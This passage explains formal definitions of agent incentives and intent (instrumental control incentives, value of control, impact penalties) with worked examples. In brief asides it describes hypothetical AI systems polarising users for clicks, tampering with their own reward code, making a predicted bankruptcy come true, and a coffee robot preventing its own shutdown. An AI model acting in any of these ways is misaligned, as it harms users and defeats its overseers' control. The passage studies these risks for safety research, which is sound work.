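Effects can also cancel because the agent itself chooses at random. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against a mirror, D is the player's throw, X is the copy in the mirror, and U is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Every round is a tie, so every policy is optimal. If the player always throws rock but the mirror shows paper, the player loses. If the player instead throws each option a third of the time while the mirror always shows paper, the player wins, ties and loses equally often, for an average utility of zero.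 The average is also zero if the mirror always shows rock or always shows scissors. Under this one policy, no alternative decision changes the expected utility through the mirror, so there is no incentive on the mirror's throw.

That verdict depends on how the modeller defines the decision's own noise, E_D. If E_D is a fair coin, the player can't throw each option exactly a third of the time. Some d then changes the expected utility under every policy the player can follow, so there is an incentive. The form of E_D never affects how much utility an agent can get from a single decision, but it can affect whether there is an incentive when several decisions tie for best. Considering only deterministic policies would give the more natural answer here, since each of them relies on the mirror.

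### A verdict without a strength

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer for each variable. Suppose expected clicks were 3 + 0.001O + D. The program would still show political posts, mostly for the click they earn directly. If opinion responded as though the posts were apolitical, and everything else still responded to the political posts, the program would lose 0.0006 clicks per user. That loss is enough to count as an instrumental control incentive, as is the loss of 2.4 clicks in the original recommender. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't give the relative strength of different incentives.

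The size of the difference between the two sides could measure the incentive's strength, but it varies with d and, where there are several optimal policies, with the policy the agent follows. To get a single number, one could take the largest difference that any d makes under each policy, then the smallest of these across the policies. This number would be positive exactly when there is an incentive in that context. It could rank the variables within one model. But it is in units of utility, so doubling every payoff would double it without changing the agent's behavior, and it couldn't be used to compare a recommender with a chess program.

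Carey's thesis also defines a related concept, subtractive intent, which includes a threshold and builds on a definition of intent that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. An agent has subtractive intent to influence a variable if, without that influence, its policy would do no better than some worse policy it could have followed. (The full definition uses minimal sets of variables and evaluates them in a model of the agent's beliefs, which may differ from reality.) In the original recommender, the program's policy would earn 2.8 clicks without its influence on opinions, fewer than the 3.8 that apolitical posts would have earned, so the program has this intent to influence opinions.

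If expected clicks were 3 + O + D instead, political posts would earn 4.8 clicks and apolitical ones 3.2. If opinion responded as it would to apolitical posts, political posts would still earn 4.2. There would be an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because removing the effect on opinion changes expected clicks from 4.8 to 4.2. But there would be no subtractive intent to influence opinion, because 4.2 still exceeds 3.2, so the program would show political posts even without that effect.

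### The test on the diagram

All of these calculations need the model's functions and probabilities, which an analyst often doesn't have. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone is sometimes enough, because it allows an instrumental control incentive on X only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, either no directed path leads from D to X or none leads from X to a utility node. Either way, U_{X_d} = U in every case, for every policy and every d, so the averages are also equal in every context. If the diagram does have such a path, that shows only that an incentive is possible.

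Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to a larger version of their lecture example, in which the lecturer wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so there may be an instrumental control incentive on both. Student illness and the number of graduate students in the class also affect attendance, but the decision affects neither, so there can't be an incentive on them. The lecturer also knows how reviewers received a recent paper, but there can't be an incentive on that either, because the decision doesn't affect it. It also has no bearing on the test results.

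No test that uses only the diagram can be stronger. Whenever there is a path from D through X to a utility, some choice of functions produces an incentive. For example, suppose every variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is 0. The agent then gets 1 if it chooses D = 1 and 0 if it chooses D = 0, so its best choice is D = 1. If X instead responds as if D were 0, the 0 passes down the rest of the path and the utility falls to 0. Other functions on the same diagram may give no incentive, as happened with anger and fear.

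In that example, anger and fear each lie on a path from the post to the click, so the test flags both, although under the definition there is no incentive on either one alone. Carey shows that a diagram allows an incentive on a set of variables if and only if at least one member lies on a path from the decision to a utility. An analyst can therefore rule out incentives on all 1,023 non-empty subsets of ten variables by checking that none of the ten lies on such a path.

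## Why this differs from value of control

Decision analysts had a measure of whether a variable is worth controlling, called value of control, long before anyone defined instrumental control incentives. Everitt and colleagues trace it to papers by Ross Shachter in 1986 and James Matheson in 1990. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010), imagine a wizard who can control an uncertain variable in whatever way best suits the decision-maker. The value of control is the highest price worth paying for this. Analysts use it to check that a model of a decision makes sense.

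In a structural causal influence model, a variable X other than the decision has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

The left side is the best expected utility the agent can get by choosing only its policy. The right side is the best it can get by also choosing a function g to replace the one that normally sets X. g may use only the old function's inputs, which are X's parents and its noise. The value of control is the right side minus the left. It is never negative, because the agent can always keep the old function.

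For the recommender, the left side is 5.2 clicks. If the program could also set users' opinions, it would polarise everyone. Showing political posts, which reduce clicks by one, would then bring no benefit, so the program would switch to apolitical ones and get 3 + 4 − 0 = 7 clicks. The value of control on opinion is therefore 7 − 5.2 = 1.8 clicks.

The program changes its policy in this calculation. If it had kept showing political posts to its polarised users, it would have got only 6 clicks. In the test for an instrumental control incentive, the program can't change its policy in this way. The wizard can also polarise a user whom no post would polarise, which never happens in U_{X_d}.

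Both tests assume a change to X that affects other things only through X. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through his son's death. The value of control over wealth would leave out the death, since wealth didn't cause it.

The wizard's freedom to choose a function, and not just a constant, matters when X carries information. Shachter and Heckerman describe a business that has to choose its inventory after seeing a forecast but before learning the demand. Suppose, for example, that demand is high or low with equal probability and the forecast is right three times out of four. The business earns 10 if its order matches demand and 0 otherwise, so it earns 7.5 on average by following the forecast. If the wizard fixed the forecast at "high", the business would learn nothing from it and would earn 5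 on average. If the wizard made the forecast always match demand, the business would earn 10. The value of control on the forecast is therefore 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, even though no constant forecast would raise earnings.

There is no instrumental control incentive on the forecast, because the order comes later and can't affect it. The same is true of anything an agent observes before it decides.

### The intervention incentive

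Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used value of control to describe what an AI system would be motivated to influence. They said an agent has an "intervention incentive" on X if X has positive value of control, and they proved a graphical test for when this is possible. The test first removes the arrows into the decision from any observations that an optimal policy can ignore, whatever the model's functions are. The diagram allows an intervention incentive on X exactly when a directed path from X to a utility node remains.

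One example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. The program also receives an estimate of the distance walked, but the tracker calculates this from the step count alone. The estimate gives the program no new information, so controlling it has no value. Controlling the tracker's firmware could be valuable, because better firmware could make the step count more accurate.

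Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this definition counts events the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause one, so the incentive doesn't help predict the program's next move. They made the same complaint about a companion concept, the "observation incentive", which a pilot would have on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Everitt and Legg co-wrote both papers, so this was partly a criticism of their own work.

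The 2019 paper comes close to making this objection. It notes that we may wish gravity were weaker but can't do much about it. It also explains why it uses the word "intervention" instead of "control": incentives should predict behaviour, so an incentive to control something should apply only to variables that the agent can influence within the model. It adds that a value doesn't have to predict behaviour. That argument suggests that "incentive" was the wrong word too. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues went back to the name "value of control" for the older concept and kept "incentive" for the newer one.

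### Four cases

A variable can have value of control, an instrumental control incentive, both or neither.

Weather can have value of control alone. Suppose an ice-cream seller decides in the evening whether to open her stall the next day. Let D = 1 if she opens it and W = 1 if the day is sunny, which happens half the time:

U = D × (10W − 2)

Suppose a stallholder earns 8 if she opens on a sunny day, loses 2 if she opens on any other day, and earns nothing if she stays at home. Half of all days are sunny, so opening earns her 3 on average. If she could make every day sunny, she would earn 8, so the value of control on the weather is 8 − 3 = 5. But opening the stall doesn't affect the weather, so W_d = W for both decisions and she has no instrumental control incentive on the weather.

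The opposite case is a lamp. Let D be the position of a switch, X whether the lamp is on, and U whether the room is lit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

X = D

U = X

The best choice is to turn the switch on, which gives a utility of 1. The value of control for the lamp is zero, because the switch already controls it perfectly and setting the lamp directly would not raise the utility. Yet if the lamp alone responded as though the switch were off, the room would be dark and the utility would fall to 0. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the lamp, which is the right result because the agent's only reason to use the switch is to affect the lamp.

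The recommender has both value of control and an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It would have neither if political posts still polarised users but clicks didn't depend on opinion, with expected clicks equal to 3 + D. The recommender would then get 4 expected clicks whatever happened to opinions.

| Model | X | Best expected utility | Best if the agent also sets X | Optimal policy, but X responds to the other decision | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
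|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream stall | Weather | 3 | 8 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Lamp | Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Recommender | Opinion | 5.2 | 7 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks ignore opinion | Opinion | 4 | 4 | 4 | No | No |

### Is it a refinement?

Everitt and colleagues introduced the instrumental control incentive in 2021 as a "refinement" of value of control, limited to variables that the agent can influence. They split the question of whether an agent would use its decision to control X into whether X is useful to control and whether the agent can control it. In a later summary, they likewise describe the incentive as covering what the agent is both interested in controlling and able to control. On the obvious reading, an instrumental control incentive is value of control plus an ability to affect X.

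This is right about diagrams. If a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X, it has a path from the decision through X to a utility node. The part of the path after X can't return to the decision, because arrows never form a loop. Deleting arrows into the decision therefore leaves that part intact, and the diagram also allows value of control on X. (The decision itself is an exception. The test for the incentive can be applied to it, but value of control is defined only for other variables.)

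A variable can have value of control without having an instrumental control incentive, so the newer test is narrower. In the fuller diagram of the recommender, every variable except the decision can have value of control. That includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them, neither of which the posts can change. Only the clicks and the user's later opinions can have an instrumental control incentive.

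Once the functions are filled in, the lamp has an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. Instrumental control incentives are therefore not a special case of value of control.

Even when X has value of control and the agent can affect X, the agent may have no instrumental control incentive on X. In the earlier example about moods, putting every user directly in the better mood would raise the average from 2 clicks to 3, so mood has value of control. Political posts affect each user's mood, but the agent has no instrumental control incentive because the effects on clicks cancel on average.

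Requiring positive value of control as well would make the word "refinement" accurate. But because a wizard can add less the better an agent already controls X, the stricter definition would exclude agents whose control was complete.

In the recommender example, the two quantities can move in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that political posts polarise a user, with everything else fixed. As long as p is above 0.45, political posts are the best choice and earn 2 + 4p clicks. The value of control on opinion is then 7 − (2 + 4p) = 5 − 4p, which falls as p rises, while the loss if opinion responds as it would to apolitical posts is 4p − 0.8, which rises with p.

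| Probability that political posts polarise a user | Best expected clicks | Value of control on opinion | Clicks lost if opinion responds to apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.2 |

As political posts become better at polarising people, the program depends more on polarisation and has less to gain from a wizard. An auditor who ranked recommenders by value of control would therefore put the most effective polariser last. The value of control stays above zero at p = 1 only because political posts lose the program a click, which the wizard would save.

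The two concepts are easy to confuse, even for the people who defined them. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that their test for value of control can't be made stronger. One case uses a model in which X is always 0 and the agent would gain 1 if it could set X to 1. They conclude that there is an "instrumental control incentive" on X, but there can't be one, because X is 0 whatever the agent decides. They evidently meant value of control, which is what they needed to prove.

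*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which is about AI systems that can alter people's preferences, has a similar problem. It describes an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on those preferences if the agent could get a different utility were it also able to "independently set" them. By that standard, the ice-cream seller would have an instrumental control incentive on the weather.

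The wording resembles an explanation by Everitt and colleagues, but theirs is more limited. They ask whether it would matter if the agent could choose D for its influence on X independently of D's other effects. Even with this power, the seller could not change the weather. The recommender could show apolitical posts while opinions responded as if the posts were political, which would get it 6.2 clicks, fewer than the 7 it could get with the wizard's help. The choice can also matter without helping. It matters a great deal for the lamp, although no choice improves on what the switch already does.

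### What each one is good for

A variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from being able to control it. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's present choice affect its utility through that variable, so this is the concept needed to predict or explain the choice. The seller opens her stall because of the weather she expects, but not in order to change the weather.

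Value of control can still be useful when the agent might have abilities that the modeller doesn't know about. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that a model is often only an approximation, and that an agent might find a way to tamper with its own reward that its designers had ruled out. They cite a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. A designer who believed that moves could affect only what happens inside the game would have drawn no arrow from moves to the program that calculates the score, so the diagram would allow no instrumental control incentive on that program. The program would still have positive value of control, because an agent that maximises its score would gain from rewriting the program.

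The same paper gives an example where the difference matters to a safety proposal. A question-answering system gets a reward if its answer turns out to be correct. If asked whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, it might say yes, scare off investors and so make its answer true. The state of the world can have both value of control and an instrumental control incentive here, because the answer affects the world and the world determines the reward.

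The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way round this, called a counterfactual oracle. After someone submits a question, a biased coin determines whether people read the answer. If it lands heads, they read it, but the system's reward is zero whatever the answer was. If it lands tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with the actual outcome.

After heads, the state of the world has neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive, because nothing in it can change the reward. After tails, it has value of control, since the system would still gain from a world that matched its answer. But it has no instrumental control incentive, because an answer that nobody reads can't change the world. The second arrangement is safe only if the answer stays secret until the machine has set the reward. If an investor read it early, the system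 would again have a way to make its prediction come true.

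## Means, costs and side effects

When the coin in Armstrong's proposal lands heads, the system's answer can change the world without affecting the reward. A change like this is a side effect. In the smallest model of one, the decision D is 0 or 1, and

S = D

U = D

The best choice is D = 1, so every optimal agent changes S from 0 to 1. The utility would still be 1 if S alone responded as though the agent had chosen D = 0, so there is no instrumental control incentive on S. Carey points out that side effects don't count even when every optimal policy affects the variable in the same way.

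People harmed by a side effect may not care whether the harm was useful to the agent. Carey therefore also defines the impact incentive, which depends only on whether the agent's best policies affect a variable.

### Impact incentives

To measure the difference, the analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a distance δ between values of the variables W, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on W, relative to that baseline, if every optimal policy π satisfies

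E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c

Here W_π and W_π′ are the values W takes under the two policies with the same noise. In the model above, let the baseline be D = 0, the distance be the absolute difference and the threshold be 0.5. S is 1 under the optimal policy and 0 under the baseline, so the distance is 1 and there is an impact incentive on S. If the baseline were D = 1, the distance would be 0, so there would be no impact incentive.

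For the original recommender, let the baseline be apolitical posts. Political posts change the opinions of 60 per cent of users, so the average distance is 0.6. There is an impact incentive at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Carey's wording leaves some doubt about this, because it requires the expectation to exceed c "for some assignment" of the noise, and an expectation already averages over all assignments. If one case were enough, there would be an impact incentive at 0.7 too, since the distance is 1 for each user whose opinion changes. The two readings differ most for rare effects. If posts polarised one user in a thousand, the average distance would be only 0.001. (The printed definition also limits W to variables that the decision can't affect. This must be a slip, because such variables never differ between policies.)

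A diagram allows an impact incentive on W exactly when the decision has a directed path to some member of W and a directed path to some utility node. No path has to lead from W to the utility. Without a path from the decision to the utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself.

Any diagram that allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable therefore also allows an impact incentive on it. But once the functions are specified, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without an impact incentive. When Ann picks a café and her calendar sends Ben to the same one, every policy is optimal. Ann could follow whatever baseline the analyst chooses and leave Ben where he would have been. So there is no impact incentive on Ben's whereabouts relative to any baseline, even though Ann relies on him to turn up.

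### Penalising impact

Designers who want an agent to leave a variable alone can subtract a penalty from its objective that grows with the variable's distance from a baseline. Researchers call this an impact measure. With a weight of λ on the penalty and a baseline of D = 0, the side-effect model becomes

S = D

U = D − λS

If λ is 2, D = 1 gives a utility of −1 and D = 0 gives 0, so the agent now chooses D = 0 and leaves S unchanged. But if S alone responded as though the agent had chosen D = 1, the utility would fall to −2. The penalty has created an instrumental control incentive on S, which had none before, because the decision already affected S and the penalty adds the missing arrow from S to the utility. As Carey explains, the agent now has a reason to control S by keeping it close to its baseline.

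A weak penalty also creates an incentive on S, even though the agent isn't keeping S close to anything. If λ is 0.5, D = 1 gives a utility of 0.5, which is more than the 0 from D = 0, so the agent still changes S. The incentive exists because utility would rise to 1 if S responded as though D were 0.

In the recommender, the penalty applies to the user's opinion, which the program already had an incentive to control. Suppose the program loses λ clicks for each user whose opinion differs from the one she would have had under apolitical posts. Political posts then score 5.2 − 0.6λ, and apolitical posts still score 3.8.

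| Penalty λ | Political posts | Apolitical posts | Best choice | Score if opinion alone responds to the other posts | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | Political | 2.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | Political | 2.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Apolitical | 4.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | Apolitical | 3.8 | No |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | Apolitical | 3.2 | Yes |

At λ = 3 the program stops polarising users but still has an incentive to change their opinions. A polarised user would bring four extra clicks and a penalty of three, so the program would score higher if opinions changed without political posts. At λ = 5 the penalty would exceed the value of the extra clicks, so the incentive is to leave opinions alone. The clicks and the penalty cancel only at λ = 4. A designer therefore can't tell from the presence of an incentive whether the penalty has worked.

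A penalty can also make an agent interfere with changes that it didn't cause. Carey sees a use for this when politically motivated creators, rather than the recommender, are driving users towards extremism. A recommender penalised for changes in users' opinions might suppress those creators' posts. But a penalty on every departure from users' old preferences would also discourage the discovery of new interests.

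How far an agent interferes depends on the baseline used to penalize its side effects. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo discusses a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This gives the agent no incentive to interfere with outside processes or offset its own effects. But the penalty misses delayed effects, and the agent has no incentive to stop an unwanted effect it has already set in motion.

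### A cost the agent tolerates

Suppose a shop can place an advertisement that brings in £2 and costs £1. D is 1 if the shop advertises, X is the bill, and U is the profit:

X = D

U = 2D − X

The shop advertises because doing so makes £1, and it would otherwise make nothing. If the bill alone were what it would have been without advertising, the profit would be £2. The two amounts differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the bill. But the shop accepts the bill for the sake of the sales and doesn't advertise in order to get it. The agent with the weak penalty is in the same position, since doubling its payoffs turns D − 0.5S into 2D − S.

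When Carey's thesis compares the incentive with intent, it says that replacing the agent's influence on the variable "decreases performance a nonzero amount". But the formula uses ≠, so an increase also satisfies it. Everitt and colleagues describe the concept more neutrally, as establishing whether an agent can influence its utility via X. The shop can do this, since the bill lowers its profit.

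The direction of the change matters to anyone who wants to prevent the effect, because an agent has a reason to resist the removal of an effect it uses, but not of one it only tolerates. If someone offered to pay the shop's bill, the shop would accept. If someone stopped political posts from polarising users, the recommender would lose 2.4 clicks per user.

One repair is to replace ≠ with <, so that for every optimal policy some d has to lower expected utility:

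E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] < E_π*[U | pa]

The incentive on the shop's bill would then disappear, while the one on users' opinions would remain. The change also helps with the two cases that neither order of "every policy" and "some d" could settle. Ann would still have an incentive on Ben's whereabouts, because she loses if he goes elsewhere. In the version of the hobby example where clicks add up, the incentive would disappear, because a program that shows hobby posts would gain from a polarised user but could not lose anything through her opinion.

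But the repair isn't complete. Suppose the shop could also buy a more expensive advertisement, D = 2, which costs £5 and brings in the same £2. The shop still buys the cheap one. If the bill alone responded as though the shop had bought the expensive one, the shop's profit would fall from £1 to −£3, so there is an incentive on the bill even with <. This is partly right, because a low bill is the shop's reason for choosing the cheap advertisement over the expensive one, but it isn't a reason to advertise in the first place. Whether an effect is a means or a cost depends on what the agent would have done instead.

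### Reasons for acting

Researchers who define intention make this comparison explicit. They start with a policy the agent has chosen and look for the effects that gave it a reason to prefer that policy to another.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) use trolley problems to study intention. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. They first find the best policy in an influence diagram and the best outcome the agent could foresee from it. They then define the agent's intention as a minimal set of nodes, with their foreseen values, whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy. Throwing the switch has a small cost, so the agent would not throw it if the five people weren't there. The agent therefore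 intends to save them. Without the man on the side track, the agent would still throw the switch, so his death is a side effect.

In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. The agent intends the trolley to hit him, but not to kill him, because the best policy would be the same if he survived. This matches an explanation that researchers often give for why people find it less acceptable to throw the switch in this version.

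Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested their model against the judgments of 100 people. The participants saw 11 track layouts with different numbers of strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. For each layout, they judged whether the agent had acted in order to kill those on one track and whether the agent had acted in order to save those on the other. They were always more likely to infer an intention to save than an intention to kill. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97, which is a close fit, but the model had five adjustable parameters and the layouts were all variations on one story.

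Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, keep the variables in the model and fix their values instead. Roughly, an agent intends to affect some variables if another action would have been at least as good had those variables still taken the values they take under the chosen action. If the five people were going to survive whatever the agent did, leaving the switch alone would be at least as good, so an agent who throws it intends to save them.

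Which effects an agent intends can depend on the set of alternative actions. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. If the five schools were going to get support anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools alone explain why he prefers the first. If he compares the first programme only with doing nothing, which is worth 0, both the schools and the clinics must be guaranteed support before doing nothing is as good, so he intends to support both. They let the analyst choose the alternatives, and suggest including a default action or one that society considers moral.

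### Adding an effect or taking it away

Carey puts this idea into the same notation as the instrumental control incentive, calls it additive intent and pairs it with subtractive intent. Let π* be the policy the agent chose and π′ a policy with lower expected utility. Let Z_π* be the values that a set of variables Z would take under π*, with the same noise. There is additive intent to influence the variables in Z, by choosing π* over π′, if

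E_π′[U_{Z_π*}] ≥ E_π*[U]

and no smaller set of variables taken from Z satisfies the same inequality. In words, the worse policy would do as well as the chosen one if it came with the chosen policy's effect on Z. Subtractive intent is the earlier condition that the chosen policy would do no better than the worse one without its own effect on Z:

E_π*[U_{Z_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U]

again with no smaller set that would do. Either kind of intent to influence Z counts as intent to influence each variable in Z.

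The minimal-set condition excludes side effects. If guaranteeing X makes another policy as good as the chosen one, guaranteeing both X and an irrelevant variable S does too, but the minimal set omits S because it isn't needed. Carey shows that additive intent is equivalent to the earlier notion of intending to affect a variable.

In the recommender, π* shows political posts and π′ shows apolitical ones. If apolitical posts came with the opinions that political posts produce, they would earn 6.2 clicks, more than 5.2, so there is additive intent to influence opinions. There is also subtractive intent, as before, because 2.8 is less than 3.8.

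Neither inequality holds for the shop when only the cheap advertisement is available. A shop that didn't advertise but received the bill anyway would make −£1, which is less than the £1 it makes by advertising. A shop that advertised but received no bill would make £2, which is more than the £0 it would make by doing nothing. The table adds the side effect from the start of this section and the two cases in which a direct path and a path through X interact.

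| Model | Chosen policy | Worse policy | Worse policy with the chosen policy's X | Chosen policy with the worse policy's X | Additive intent | Subtractive intent | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 5.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Side effect, U = D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Shop's bill | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Both paths needed, U = D × X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
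| Either path enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

The fourth row is the patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin. Aspirin alone wouldn't cure him, so there is no additive intent to influence his aspirin-taking, although the drug would be useless without it. Subtractive intent covers this case. In the last row the direct path is enough, so the chosen policy loses nothing without X, but X would have been enough for the worse policy. Only additive intent is present there. (In the example of anger and fear, additive intent covers each feeling separately and subtractive intent covers them only as a pair.)

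Carey considers subtractive intent the closer of the two to an instrumental control incentive, because both start from the optimal policy and remove its influence on the variable. Subtractive intent and the incentive match in every row of the table except the shop's, where removing that influence raises the utility instead of lowering it.

When a more expensive advertisement is also available, these definitions give a separate answer for each alternative to the cheap one. The expensive advertisement would be as profitable as the cheap one if it had the cheap one's bill, and the cheap one would be as unprofitable as the expensive one if it had the expensive one's bill. The shop therefore has both kinds of intent to influence the bill by choosing the cheap advertisement over the expensive one, but neither kind by choosing the cheap one over no advertisement.

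Intent also depends on the policy an agent actually follows, not on every optimal policy. In the original hobby example, a program could get a click either by polarising a user or by showing posts about her hobby, so there was no instrumental control incentive on her opinion. But if training produces the program that polarises her, that program has both additive and subtractive intent to influence her opinion by choosing political posts over apolitical ones. An engineer needs to know this to explain why a particular system acted as it did.

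### When there are several reasons

An agent may have more than one reason for a decision. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb where two people are having lunch, because he wants both of them dead. Either death would be reason enough, so if he had learned that one of them would die anyway, he would still have planted the bomb to kill the other. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither, so the definitions use sets.

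The same pattern occurs with two benefits of different sizes:

X = D

Y = D

U = X + 3Y

Choosing D = 1 gives 4 and choosing D = 0 gives 0. D = 0 would give 1 if it came with X = 1, 3 if it came with Y = 1, and 4 if it came with both. Only the last matches D = 1, so the smallest set that satisfies the additive inequality is the pair of X and Y. The agent intends to influence X, but only as part of that pair. Subtractive intent has the same result. D = 1 would give 3 without its effect on X and 1 without its effect on Y, and it would be no better than D = 0 only without either effect.

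There is an instrumental control incentive on each variable separately, because 3 and 1 both differ from 4.

Now suppose the modeller leaves Y out and draws its contribution as a direct arrow from the decision to the utility:

X = D

U = X + 3D

The situation being modelled has not changed, and D = 1 still gives 4. But D = 0 with X = 1 gives only 1, and the model has no second variable to make up the difference, so additive intent to influence X disappears. Subtractive intent also disappears, because D = 1 without its effect on X still gives 3. The incentive on X remains, because removing that effect still lowers the payoff from 4 to 3. If the modeller had instead kept Y and left out X, intent to influence Y would have disappeared in the same way, although Y provides three-quarters of the payoff.

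A cost of acting also changes which variables count as means. Suppose choosing D = 1 reduces utility by k, so that U = X + 3Y − kD. The additive and subtractive tests give the same results for every k in this table.

| Cost k | Utility of D = 1 | D = 0 with X = 1 | D = 0 with Y = 1 | D = 0 with both | Variables the agent intends to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | X and Y, only as a pair |
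| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Y |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | X and Y, each on its own |

When acting is free, the agent would act for either benefit alone. At a cost of 2, the benefit from Y is worth the cost and the benefit from X isn't, so X is a welcome extra. At a cost of 3.5, only the two benefits together are worth the cost. The instrumental control incentives are the same in all three cases, because the agent would always lose 1 without its effect on X and 3 without its effect on Y.

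The minimal-set condition can also leave out something the agent clearly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10, the job they lead to at 10, and the effort of studying at −1. If she studies, her total is 19. If she were guaranteed good grades without studying, she would get the job too, for a total of 20, so grades alone explain why she studies. A guarantee of the job alone would give her only 10 without studying. The job is therefore in no minimal set, and by this definition she doesn't intend to get it.

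They repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. If the value of the grades comes from that accomplishment, the student needs guarantees of both accomplishment and the job to be as well off without studying, so she intends both. The instrumental control incentive doesn't need the added variable, because her utility would fall from 19 to 9 if the job alone responded as though she hadn't studied.

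### Particular outcomes, causes and goals

In a theory of blame, knowing that an agent meant to influence a variable may not be enough. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient survives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, under which an agent intends to bring about a value if it intends to affect the variable and the value is the best one it considers possible.

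In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that the best possible value may be one the agent can't bring about. Their example is a recommender that gets a reward when a user watches. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender an especially high reward whatever it shows. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends her to watch by falling asleep and doesn't intend her to watch because of its posts.

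In their own definition, an agent intends an outcome in particular settings of the noise. They guarantee the outcome in only those settings and check whether another policy would then do as well. Both the set of variables and the set of settings must be minimal. If the user would have fallen asleep anyway in some setting, the guarantee makes no difference there, so that setting is left out. The program therefore intends her to watch only in cases where its choice affects whether she does.

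From this, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's model of the world. An actual cause is a cause of a particular event. The basic test is whether the event would not have happened under a different decision. The full definition also allows some other variables to be held at their actual values, which helps when a backup cause would have produced the same event. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would otherwise have broken, her throw is still a cause, because the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown.

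Carey cites the result as an equivalence, but it holds in only one direction. In Ward and colleagues' own example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. His decision caused the loss, but he didn't intend it, because he would have lit the fire even if something else were going to destroy the car.

Ward and colleagues connect intention to instrumental goals through the example of a robot that fetches coffee. To succeed, the robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off first. It could skip any step that was going to happen anyway, so it intends all of them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent in a given diagram can intend an outcome of a variable exactly when a path leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The same test applies to instrumental control incentives, and they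 take this to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a diagram shows only which incentives and intentions are possible. The shop's bill is on such a path, and there is an incentive to control it but no intention. Ward and colleagues distinguish intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from the incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)" from gaining control of the variable through the decision. The words "or suffer" allow for tolerated costs. The appendix to their paper, which Everitt co-wrote, restates the incentive with the words "there exists" between the policy and d, the order that suits Ann and Ben.

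### Testing for intention from outside

Applying these definitions requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility function, which may both be unknown. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a behavioural test, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition if the agent adapts optimally to every such guarantee and departs from an alternative policy only for a strict gain in utility.

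This test has been applied to agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course, which by this test is evidence that they intended to get the coin.

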